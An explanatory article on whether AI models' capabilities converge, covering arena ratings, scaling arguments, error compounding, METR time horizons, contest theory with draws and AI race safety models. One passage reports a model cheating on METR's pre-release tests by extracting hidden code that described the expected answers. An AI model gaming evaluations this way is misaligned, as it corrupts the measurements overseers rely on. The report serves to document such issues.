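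Ratings give only indirect evidence. In the votes released in July 2025, the top ten models were within 63 rating points of each other, so the first would have an expected score of 59% against the tenth. A single set of ratings can't show whether the gaps between models are narrowing. The number of tied ranks isn't a reliable guide either, because changes in the rating method can affect it. In the same month, Arena began giving less weight to the models that appear most often, which widened the margins of error and produced more tied ranks without any change in the models.

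Models with similar ratings on ordinary prompts can differ more on harder ones. In November 2025 LMArena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level prompts, which it selects for specificity and depth of reasoning. These make up 5.5% of all prompts, whereas its older "hard" category includes about a third. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the expert and general ratings of 139 models. On general prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,460 points and xAI's Grok 4.1 had 1,465, but on expert prompts Claude had 1,545 and Grok had 1,440.

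A five-point rating lead corresponds to an expected score of 51%, and a 105-point lead to 65%. If 36% of votes are ties in both cases, a model with the smaller lead would need more than 8,000 direct contests to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, while a model with the larger lead would need only about 17.

However, LMArena picked an extreme example, since Claude Opus 4.5 gained more from the switch to expert prompts than any other model, while Grok 4.1 lost ground. Expert prompts can also narrow the gap between models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained nine points, while the older Gemini 2.5 models gained between 14 and 40.

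The comparison also changes both the prompts and the judges, because the person who writes a difficult prompt also judges the answers. LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. Experts may also want different qualities in an answer, which would explain why Claude and Grok changed places. Fewer ties may not be the main reason for the wider gaps, since Tang and colleagues found no clear difference in tie rates between moderately easy prompts and very hard ones.

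Another way to get harder questions is to let the models write them for each other. In *LivingArena*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) had ten models take turns as questioner and answerer over 3,600 rounds, while three other models checked that each question was valid and marked the answers. Five of the ten answered between 96% and 98.6% of the valid questions correctly, which leaves little room to rank them.

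Those five differed much more as questioners. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exposed a mistake by its opponent in 23% of its attempts, compared with 5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, although the DeepSeek model was the second most accurate at answering. The mistakes often reflected a weakness in the subject rather than bad luck. When a questioner returned to a subject in which its opponent had already made a mistake, the opponent failed 31% of the time, compared with 7% in subjects where it had not.

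## When small differences in reliability become large ones

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that even if one developer keeps outspending everyone else on compute, its rivals will come so close that its lead stops mattering. The paper compares a leading developer, whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a small one that never spends more than $1,000 on training a model.

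### A growing budget against a fixed one

Each year, better hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms make that computation 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute (its compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data) therefore grows 3.9-fold a year on an unchanged budget. The leader's grows 14-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. Loss falls as a power of effective compute C:

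loss = A × C^(−α) + L₀.

L₀ is a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. They set α at 0.155, so a tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30% of the loss above the floor. If both developers start with effective compute C₀, the gap between them after t years is

gap = A × C₀^(−α) × [3.9^(−αt) − 14^(−αt)].

The table shows the result with their constants.

| Years | Leader's spending, relative to the small developer's | Small developer's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
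|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The gap opens because the leader's loss falls faster, then closes as the leader runs out of loss to remove while the small developer is still improving. With these constants the gap peaks after 3.3 years, but if α is 0.057, a value from earlier research on scaling, it peaks after about ten.

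Nobody could follow the leader's spending path to the last row, where a single training run would cost more than $100 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy. But the conclusion doesn't depend on spending that much. When Gundlach and colleagues stopped the growth in spending after five years, the gap was little different, because extra compute was by then bringing very little improvement.

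As the gap shrinks, the two models also become harder to tell apart, as chess engines do when more of their games are drawn. The number of tokens (words or parts of words) that an ideal observer needs to be 95% sure which model predicts text better is about 2.65 divided by the gap. That is 13 tokens at the peak and about 220 after 20 years.

People who only run models catch up much faster than those who train them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls by a factor of nine each year, so a fixed budget soon pays for the best model available.

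Their evidence is mixed. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models by 2025. But when they grouped models by size, as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they call the data inconclusive. The price comparison is also weak support for the theory, because scores on such a test bunch together near its ceiling anyway.

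### Measures with and without a maximum

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by the same three researchers and two others, examines the choice of measure. It proves that the gap between the two developers always closes on a bounded measure (one with a maximum), because both scores rise towards the same limit. The proof assumes only that performance never falls as compute grows, that it changes smoothly, and that the small developer's effective compute keeps growing exponentially.

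On an unbounded measure P, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, or in symbols

P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞.

This result also requires that the slope of P plotted against log log C eventually either only rises or only falls. This excludes measures that alternate forever between spurts and plateaus.

The double logarithm comes from the exponential growth of compute. With the growth rates above, the natural logarithm of effective compute rises by 2.64 a year for the leader and 1.37 for the small developer. The difference between these logarithms grows without limit, but their ratio approaches 1.93. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap on this scale approaches 0.66.

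Very few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C, which rises by only 0.69 when compute, C, increases from 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ operations. In practice, whether a gap closes usually depends on whether the measure has a maximum.

| Measure | Growth with effective compute | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a fixed test | Levels off at a maximum | Closes |
| log log C | Extremely slow | Stays constant |
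| Error rate in powers of ten | In step with log C | Widens steadily |
| Length of task completed | As a power of C | Widens exponentially |

Accuracy and error rate contain the same information, but accuracy levels off as it nears 100%, while the error rate can keep falling by the same factor. Engineers often express reliability as a number of nines, so that 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts errors tenfold. Fogelson and colleagues argue that a model's error rate falls roughly as a power of compute, as loss does, so the number of nines rises with the logarithm of compute and never levels off. Each halving of the error rate requires multiplying compute by about 90.

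Suppose both developers start with models that are 95% accurate, and their error rates fall at the same pace as loss in the example above. After ten years the leader's model is 99.92% accurate and the small developer's is 99.40%. After twenty years their accuracies are less than a tenth of a percentage point apart. But the small developer's model makes 7 times as many errors after ten years and 52 times as many after twenty. In a task-by-task comparison, the share of ties would therefore approach 100% while the leader's win-to-loss odds kept growing.

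The ratio of error rates keeps growing only if compute can push errors to zero. If unclear requests made every model fail on another 0.5% of tasks regardless of its compute, the ratio would be 1.9 after ten years and 1.1 after twenty. The number of nines would also have a maximum, and the gap in nines would close.

Games show the same split between measures. A chess engine's chance of beating a human champion can't exceed 100%, and by that measure cheap devices have already caught up with supercomputers. The odds of winning a game without draws have no such limit, so Fogelson and colleagues class them as unbounded. They acknowledge that perfect play can limit the odds in practice, as it did when Jones's Hex programs stopped improving.

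### Twenty steps in a row

Small differences in error rates matter more when a task has many steps. Suppose one model completes each step correctly 99% of the time, another does so 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. Over 20 steps, the first model succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰) and the second about 36% (0.95²⁰).

| Steps in the task | Better model succeeds | Other model succeeds | Ties | Better model's win-to-loss odds |
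|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 94% | 5.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 75% | 5.7 to 1 |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 41% | 8.0 to 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | 63% | 97 to 1 |

Ties become rarer as tasks gain more steps, then more common again once both models usually fail. When there is no tie, the odds that the more reliable model wins keep rising as steps are added. In the Rasch model, by contrast, making a task harder leaves those odds unchanged.

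The length of task that a model completes with a given probability is another way to compare the two. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula. If each step succeeds with probability p, the number of steps the model can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of s = 50%, the task length H is about 69 steps when each step is 99% reliable and 14 when each is 95% reliable. When errors are rare, H is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to slow down while the length of task a model can complete is still growing exponentially. Shukla saw vanishing returns in a rise from 90% to 95%, but if those scores were the reliability of a single step, the length of task a model completes half the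 time would grow from about 7 steps to 14.

### Do errors really compound?

The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same at every step and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for illustration, and their own experiments contradict the first.

In one study, models received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model was given one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest of the seven models in the main experiment were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

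The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. Even with a completely correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation was part of the cause. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did. Very large models coped with long conversations, but earlier mistakes still made new ones more likely.

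That effect disappeared in models that reason before answering. Qwen3 models that do this did just as well at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Constant reliability is therefore a better assumption for reasoning models than for older, non-reasoning ones, at least in this exercise.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 processed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, these results imply accuracies per step of 99.99%, 99.95%, 99.94% and 99.81%. A test of single steps would therefore have put all four models within 0.2 percentage points of each other, even though GPT-5 could process 18 times as many words as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task is artificial, since a program of a few lines would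 do the sum perfectly. All four models also date from 2025.

Error correction can widen or narrow the gap. Suppose the model with 99% step reliability notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, while the one with 95% fixes half. The first can then complete tasks of about 690 steps half the time, and the second tasks of about 27 steps, a ratio of 25 instead of the 5 without error correction. Better checking can also make up for lower reliability. If automatic checks catch nine in ten of the weaker model's mistakes and the stronger model catches only half of its own, both complete tasks of about 138 steps half the time.

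On realistic tasks, failures aren't spread evenly over steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed in every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If GPT-5 had an even chance of succeeding in each attempt, it would be expected to succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. Many failures must therefore come from something particular about the task, such as a skill the model lacks, rather than from bad luck at some step.

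When a model lacks a skill that a task requires, greater reliability on the other steps doesn't help. Two models missing the same skill will tie on tasks that require it, however long those tasks are. The compounding formula therefore probably exaggerates the value of a small improvement in step reliability on varied work. It fits best where a task repeats steps the model already knows how to do.

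### How long a task can AI complete?

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, applies the idea of task length to real work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, records how long their successful attempts take, and fits a curve that relates each model's chance of success to those times. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the model usually finishes several times faster than a person.

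The horizon has no maximum, but the tasks used to estimate it limit how high an estimate can go. To put an upper limit on a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. By February 2026 these were running out, and METR (2026) described even its expanded set as nearly saturated in that month's progress report.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is close to the five hours measured for the previous version, Opus 4.5, and the upper end is about 13 times that five-hour measurement. METR's David Rein called the Opus 4.6 measurement "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

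Other choices also affect the estimates. METR (2026) reported in March that the set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Reasonable alternatives to its usual curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

If steps were independent, the 50% horizon should be 3.1 times the 80% horizon. METR's original work found a ratio of about five, which seems to show that success declines more gradually with task length than independent steps would predict, but doubling the 80% horizon would reduce that ratio to 2.5. The uneven results on tasks of similar length are stronger evidence against independent steps.

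Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. He reanalysed results for 26 systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely increased between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A model with ten times the horizon of its rival may therefore be far ahead or only slightly ahead, depending on how long the two horizons are.

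Trends are more reliable than individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of accounting for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts was enough to raise them by 28% to 47%.

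Cheating also complicates estimates of a model's time horizon. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard software. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated these attempts that the result was hard to interpret.

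In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

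Progress is less impressive on work that a program can't check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### What could keep the gap open

Even on a bounded measure, convergence may take a long time. Using METR's figures, Fogelson and colleagues start a leading model and a fixed-budget model at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023, then let the fixed-budget model follow the same path at 55% of the speed. In the program published with their paper, the gap in success rates peaks at 34 percentage points in late 2026 for one-hour tasks and at 47 points around the start of 2028 for four-hour tasks.

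By 2040 the two models are within a quarter of a point of each other on four-hour tasks, but the leader's time horizon is about 8,000 times as long. Fogelson and colleagues present these figures as an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that horizons double every seven months. Recent growth has been faster, and at that pace both peaks would come earlier.

Secrecy could delay convergence much longer. In the theory, every developer benefits from better algorithms, but companies may keep their discoveries to themselves. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this because the information could help other developers progress faster.

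In an extreme case of the original model, where the leader kept all algorithmic progress to itself and shared only hardware improvements, the gap in loss would peak at 0.55 instead of 0.20. It would take 41 years from the start to fall to 0.10, compared with about nine if everyone benefited from that progress. Fogelson and colleagues point out that the gap still closes eventually as long as some progress is shared, but a delay of decades could outlast the period in which the lead matters.

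The original argument also assumes all models learn to predict the same body of human text. Developers increasingly train models by trial and error, or on material produced by other models. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their conclusion holds for such training, because the leading model may learn skills that the human text doesn't contain.

A reward for being first can also persist as models converge. The leader's model is always at least slightly better, so every contract awarded to the best model would still go to the leader, however small the difference became.

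### Choosing a measure

Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Once nearly every piece is correct, a better model helps this engineer little. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project at an acceptable risk of failure, and can keep benefiting from better models. Accuracy is therefore a suitable measure for the first engineer and task length for the second, even if both use the same model.

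The second engineer's projects must be hard to divide. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand copies of a model could each solve one. If people can split a project into short pieces and check each one, accuracy on a single piece is the more useful measure.

The length of task a model can complete also depends on how reliable it must be. If steps are independent, tasks that a model completes 99% of the time are about 69 times shorter than tasks it completes half the time. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

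For routine work, the cost of failures is often a better guide than accuracy or the ratio of error rates. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks a month and each failure costs $10 to fix. With the error rates from the earlier example, the leader's model would save it about $520 a month after ten years but only $70 after twenty, even though the ratio of errors rises from 7 to 52. The better model becomes more valuable only if the company runs more tasks or each failure does more damage. With ten times as many tasks by year twenty, the saving would be about $710. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of harm from misbehaving AI, which could increase even as incidents become rarer if more capable systems do more damage each time.

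Some uses depend on whether a model crosses a threshold. A model that can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not a better one exists. The main question then is when cheaper models will cross the same threshold. Other factors in misuse, such as how many targets an attacker can reach or how fast, have no obvious maximum.

A measure also has to reflect the work that people want done. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates based on METR's horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that difference is expected, because METR designs self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success and warns that most jobs are messier.

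Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any existing scale can measure the size of an improvement. One degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but one point on a benchmark may be a trivial gain or a huge one. Benchmarks can still show which model is better, but to measure how much better, it is safer to count something the user already values, such as hours saved or failures avoided.

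Even a realistic pass mark can hide differences if it is too high. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that lead its general index of AI capability, so all six tie by that pass mark.

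## How draws change the incentive to spend in an AI race

A ceiling on performance may reduce the incentive to spend in an AI race, because outspending a rival brings few extra wins when most contests end in draws. The effect depends on how spending changes the chance of a draw and on what each side receives when nobody wins. Economists have studied both questions with contest success functions.

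### Contest functions with draws

Suppose two rivals spend x and y, and let X = x^m and Y = y^m, where m is the decisiveness exponent. Under Tullock's rule, which has no draws, the first rival wins with probability X / (X + Y).

The best-known way to allow draws adds a constant s to the denominator, so the first side wins with probability X / (s + X + Y). According to Jia and colleagues, the formula suits patent races, to which Loury applied it in 1979. Blavatskyy derived it from axioms in *Contest success function with the possibility of a draw* (2010). The probability of a draw is s / (s + X + Y), which falls as total spending rises. If s is 20 and m is 1, rivals who spend 1 each draw 91% of the time, while rivals who spend 10 each draw half the time. A falling draw rate makes sense for a patent race in which a draw means that neither firm has made the invention. In chess, by contrast,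 draws become more common when both sides use more computation.

Hao Jia's *Contests with the Probability of a Draw* (2012) assumes that each side's performance depends on both spending and luck, and that a side wins only if it outperforms its rival by a large enough margin. If the required margin is a fixed difference, the model gives Blavatskyy's formula again. If it is a fixed ratio, the first side wins with probability X / (X + cY), where c is greater than 1, as in the Rao–Kupper model of draws. Equal rivals then draw with probability (c − 1)/(c + 1), however much they spend.

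*Contests with draws* (Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak, 2019) raises Tullock's winning chance to a power k. With k = 2, for example, a candidate for promotion has to beat a rival at two separate tasks, and they draw if each wins one. Equal rivals draw with probability 1 − 2^(1−k), again regardless of how much they spend. Estimates of k for the leading European football leagues are close to 1.44, which implies that equal teams draw 26% of their games. This formula and Jia's ratio version fit football results better than Blavatskyy's, in which draws depend on the two teams' total investment.

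In none of these formulas do equal rivals draw more often as both grow stronger.

### When spending makes draws more likely

The following contest function does have that property. It is an illustration and doesn't come from the papers above, although its draw term has the same form as Glickman's. A win for the first side, a draw and a win for the second side occur in the proportions

x^m : v(xy)^(m(1+b)/2) : y^m.

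Here v sets how common draws are, and b sets how their frequency changes as both sides spend more. With b = −1 this is Blavatskyy's formula, and with b = 0 it is Davidson's model. If b is positive, equal rivals draw more often as their spending rises. Glickman's estimate for tournament chess corresponds to b = 0.12. As in Davidson's model, the draw term doesn't affect the win-to-loss odds, which are (x/y)^m.

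Suppose the prize is worth V, a draw splits it equally, and each side cares only about its average payoff. The first side's payoff is V times its expected score, minus x. From the earlier identity, with D as the draw rate,

expected score = ½ + ½(1 − D) × (odds − 1)/(odds + 1).

When x equals y, the last fraction is zero, and it rises by m/(2x) for each extra unit of spending. The draw rate changes too, but it multiplies a fraction that is still zero, so a small change in D has no effect on the score. One more unit of spending therefore adds mV(1 − D)/(4x) to the expected prize. Each side stops when this gain equals the one unit it costs, which gives

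spending by each side = mV(1 − D)/4.

The second derivative of the payoff at this point, −(1 + mbD)/x, is negative when b is zero or more, so a small move in either direction makes a side worse off.

If m = 1, b = 1, v = 1.8 and the prize is 400, each side spends 10. Wins, draws and losses are then in the ratio 10 : 180 : 10, so 90% of contests are draws, and the formula gives the same spending, 400 × 0.1/4 = 10. Against a rival that spends 10, a side's payoff is 4,000x/(19x + 10) − x, which has a single peak at x = 10, so neither a small nor a large change in spending would raise it. Without draws, each side would spend 100.

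A side that doubled its spending from 10 units to 20 would win twice as often as it lost, but its expected score would rise only from 50% to 51.3%. That gain would be worth about 5 units, but the extra spending would be 10.

Spending in this example also rises more slowly than the prize. A prize ten times larger raises spending only 3.3-fold, to 33, because the draw rate climbs to 97%. With Glickman's b of 0.12 and the same starting point, spending would rise about eightfold. Better algorithms reduce spending. If each unit of money bought ten times as much effective compute, the rivals would spend 3.3 each instead of 10, though their effective compute would more than triple. In the contest without draws, they would still spend 100.

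If a draw destroys the prize, spending falls further. One more unit of spending still improves a side's odds, but it also raises the draw rate by mbD(1 − D)/(2x), and half of the new draws replace wins. The result is

spending by each side = mV(1 − D)(1 − bD)/4.

In the numerical case, each side spends 4.3 and 79% of contests are draws. More generally, if a draw gives each side a share δ of the prize, the last factor becomes 1 − (1 − 2δ)bD. If both sides value a draw at more than half the prize, this factor is greater than one, because extra spending makes a draw more likely.

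The next table compares the four contest functions when a draw splits the prize and m is 1. The last two columns show how much equal rivals spend, as a percentage of what they would spend under the same formula without draws.

| Contest function | First side's chance of winning | Draw rate between equals as both spend more | Spending at a 50% draw rate | Spending at a 90% draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
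| Blavatskyy | X / (s + X + Y) | Falls | 50% | 10% |
| Jia, ratio version | X / (X + cY) | Stays the same | 75% | 19% |
| Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak | (X / (X + Y))^k | Stays the same | 100% | 43% |
| Illustration with b above 0 | X / (X + Y + v(XY)^((1+b)/2)) | Rises | 50% | 10% |

Draws reduce spending less in the middle two rows because they also make the odds steeper. Having to win two tasks squares a candidate's odds, which doubles the exponent and exactly offsets the halving of decisive results. At a k of 1.44, spending is 6% higher than without draws. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak show that this holds even if a draw is worth nothing.

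For chess engines, the last row is probably the better guide. In the Stockfish matches, the exponent for extra thinking time fell from 2.1 to 1.7 as longer games produced more draws, so steeper odds did not make up for the wins that became draws.

### What the rivals are competing for

The calculation so far assumes that a draw ends the contest. The next table keeps the same numbers, with a prize of 400 and m = 1, but changes the rule for awarding the prize.

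| Rule for the prize | Average total spending by each side |
|---|---|
| One contest without draws | 100 |
| One contest, and a draw splits the prize | 10 |
| One contest, and a draw destroys the prize | 4.3 |
| Rounds until somebody wins, with new spending each round | 69 |
| Rounds until somebody wins, with spending only at the start | 100 |
| The whole prize for the higher rank, however small the lead | 200 |
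| 200 for each side that crosses a threshold, which costs 10 | 10 |

A ceiling has much less effect when rivals keep playing after a draw, since the chance of eventually winning depends only on the odds. If each side builds its system once and then uses it in every round, draws don't reduce spending at all. If they have to pay again each round, as AI developers do when they train a new generation of models, each spends 8.2 a round for an average of 8.4 rounds.

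The average total in that case is mV/(4 + 2mbD). With b = 0 it would be 100, the same as without draws. The total is lower here because heavy spending in one round makes another costly round more likely. The formula assumes that the prize doesn't lose value while the rivals wait and that neither runs out of money.

A reward for rank removes the calming effect if the judge can detect any lead. The contest then becomes an all-pay auction, in which two equal rivals spend 200 each on average, so their combined spending equals the whole prize on average. But Fogelson and colleagues point out that chance often affects who comes first. In that case, the incentive to spend again depends on how sharply a developer's probability of being first responds to its spending.

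If each side is rewarded for reaching a fixed standard, neither has a reason to go beyond it. For example, a company that needs AI to process invoices reliably may be equally happy with any supplier whose model can do so. But a fixed standard makes the race less intense only if those who reach it later are also rewarded. If the first to reach it gets the whole reward, the rivals will compete to get there sooner.

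Some leads fall between these extremes and pay only while they last, as on a bounded measure where rivals eventually catch up. Developers may still spend heavily on such a lead if it lasts long enough to win customers who rarely switch. The commercial case for ever-larger training runs therefore depends on which kinds of performance developers can charge for, as Fogelson and colleagues argue.

### When a lead speeds up the next round of research

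A lead in AI can grow by itself, because AI can help develop its successor. Suppose the ratio between two developers' capabilities is raised to the power 1.25 with each new generation of models. A 5% lead becomes 16% after five generations and 58% after ten. If copying and diminishing returns made the power 0.75 instead, the same lead would shrink to 1.2% after five generations.

This feedback changes the value of today's spending. If the prize depends on capabilities five generations from now, a power of 1.25 roughly triples the decisiveness exponent of today's spending. At a 90% draw rate, each side in the numerical case would then spend about 31 instead of 10.

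A ceiling on current products does little to stop this process. Two companies' chatbots may tie on almost every request from ordinary users while one company has a better system for designing experiments. The ceiling makes the race less intense only if it also limits how much AI can improve the research, or if the trailing company can copy the results quickly.

In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm's new capabilities become visible to its rival, and start to generate profits and risks, only after a deployment lag. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger secret lead before its rival responds, which makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down. Ties between publicly released models would reveal little about such a lead.

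### How levelling rivals can raise total spending

When one side is clearly stronger, the weaker side may hardly compete, which lets the stronger side spend less too. A ceiling that brings them level can reverse this. In *Caps on Political Lobbying*, Che and Gale (1998) modelled this effect as an all-pay auction in which two lobbyists value a political prize differently and the government may limit what each can spend.

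Suppose the prize is worth 100 to the favourite and 50 to the underdog. Without a cap on spending, the favourite wins 75% of the time. It spends 25 on average and the underdog spends 12.5, for a total of 37.5. With a cap of 24, both spend 24, because an even chance of winning is worth 25 to the underdog and the favourite can't outspend it. Total spending rises to 48, and the favourite's chance of winning falls to 50%.

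In general, if the prize is worth v₁ to the favourite and v₂ to the underdog, a cap raises total spending when it lies between

v₂(v₁ + v₂)/(4v₁) and v₂/2.

In the example, a cap between 18.75 and 25 increases total spending, a lower cap reduces it, and a cap between 25 and 50 leaves the expected total unchanged. Che and Gale note that limits on each firm's research spending could likewise increase total research spending and make an innovation arrive sooner.

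A performance ceiling works like such a cap if money spent after reaching it is wasted. Suppose perfect performance costs 24 and two perfect systems share the prize. Both rivals pay 24 and all their contests are draws, yet their total spending is 48, compared with 37.5 when the favourite usually won. As better algorithms make perfection cheaper, total spending jumps when the cost drops below 25 and then declines. It falls below 37.5 only when perfection costs less than 18.75. A high draw rate can therefore accompany very high spending if the ceiling is expensive to reach.

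A low spending cap can also attract new competitors. Without a cap, only the two lobbyists who value the prize most spend anything. If four lobbyists valued it at 100, 50, 45 and 40, a cap of 9.9 would make it worthwhile for all four to spend the maximum, for a total of 39.6.

These results depend on a rigid limit. Che and Gale's 2006 reply reports Kaplan and Wettstein's finding that a cap has no effect if exceeding it only raises the cost of spending gradually. A ceiling that developers approach but never quite reach may also leave room for costly improvements, especially if rank decides the prize. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* adds that a lower cap can raise spending in a particular contest, but always lowers the total spending expected before it is known how much the lobbyists value the prize. Making two particular AI rivals more equal could therefore intensify their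 race even if a general limit would reduce spending on average.

Making draws more rewarding has the opposite effect when one side can't afford to keep up. Vesperoni and Yıldızparlak find that the richer side then cuts its spending closer to its rival's to make a draw more likely, while the poorer side has no money to spend more. They suggest this helps explain why football leagues moved from two points for a win to three. The change reduced the value of a draw from half a win to a third of one, which should make teams try harder. By the same logic, a developer with plentiful compute might use less of it against a rival short of chips if both could prosper after a draw.

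### Do close races make rivals less careful?

Developers can also try to gain an advantage by skipping safety work. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1 and gets a score equal to its capability minus that level. The team with the highest score always wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

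If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. Suppose the leader chooses safety s and leads by Δ. To overtake it, the second team has to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its payoff from winning. If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as

s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader chooses 40% safety with a lead of 0.2 but only 10% with a lead of 0.05. Two equally capable teams take no precautions. A close race is dangerous in this model because the slightest advantage wins the whole prize, so there are no draws to make the competition less intense.

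Information about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk if nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the assumption that the top score always wins. In its model, the odds of winning are e^(λ × lead), where e is now the usual mathematical constant and λ measures decisiveness. The model's payoffs imply that two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety level of 2/(λ × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, that is 50% when λ is 4 and 10% when λ is 20. As λ grows without limit, safety falls to zero, as in the earlier model.

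Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When capabilities are published, states that learn they are close cut safety sharply, while those that learn they are far apart compete less. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. A ceiling that made small leads matter less would therefore make even a close race safer, provided it applied to the contest that decides the prize.

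In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different conclusion about some close races. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance, so the laggard may catch up. Each state can wait, deploy a safer version of the technology, or deploy a more capable version that is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster for both.

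If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it uses the risky technology because it has little chance of winning otherwise. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

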